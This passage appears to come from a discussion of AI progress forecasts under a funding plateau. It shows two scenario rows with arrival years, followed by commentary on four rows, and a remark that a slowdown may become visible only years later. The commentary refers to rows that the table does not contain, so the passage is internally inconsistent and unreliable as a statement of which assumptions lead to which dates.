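| Threefold a year, no ceilings, unaffected | 2034 |
| Sped up 2.5 to 3 times from 2026, no ceilings | 2029 to 2030 |

The second row seems the most reasonable default for a funding plateau. The first keeps ceilings that measured progress may already have passed, and the third assumes that research no longer needs more computing. The last extrapolates from about a year of faster progress at one company to a system that may need quite different abilities.

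The effect of a plateau on progress may take years to become clear. The commenter who estimated how quickly research would slow also expected that, if computing growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.
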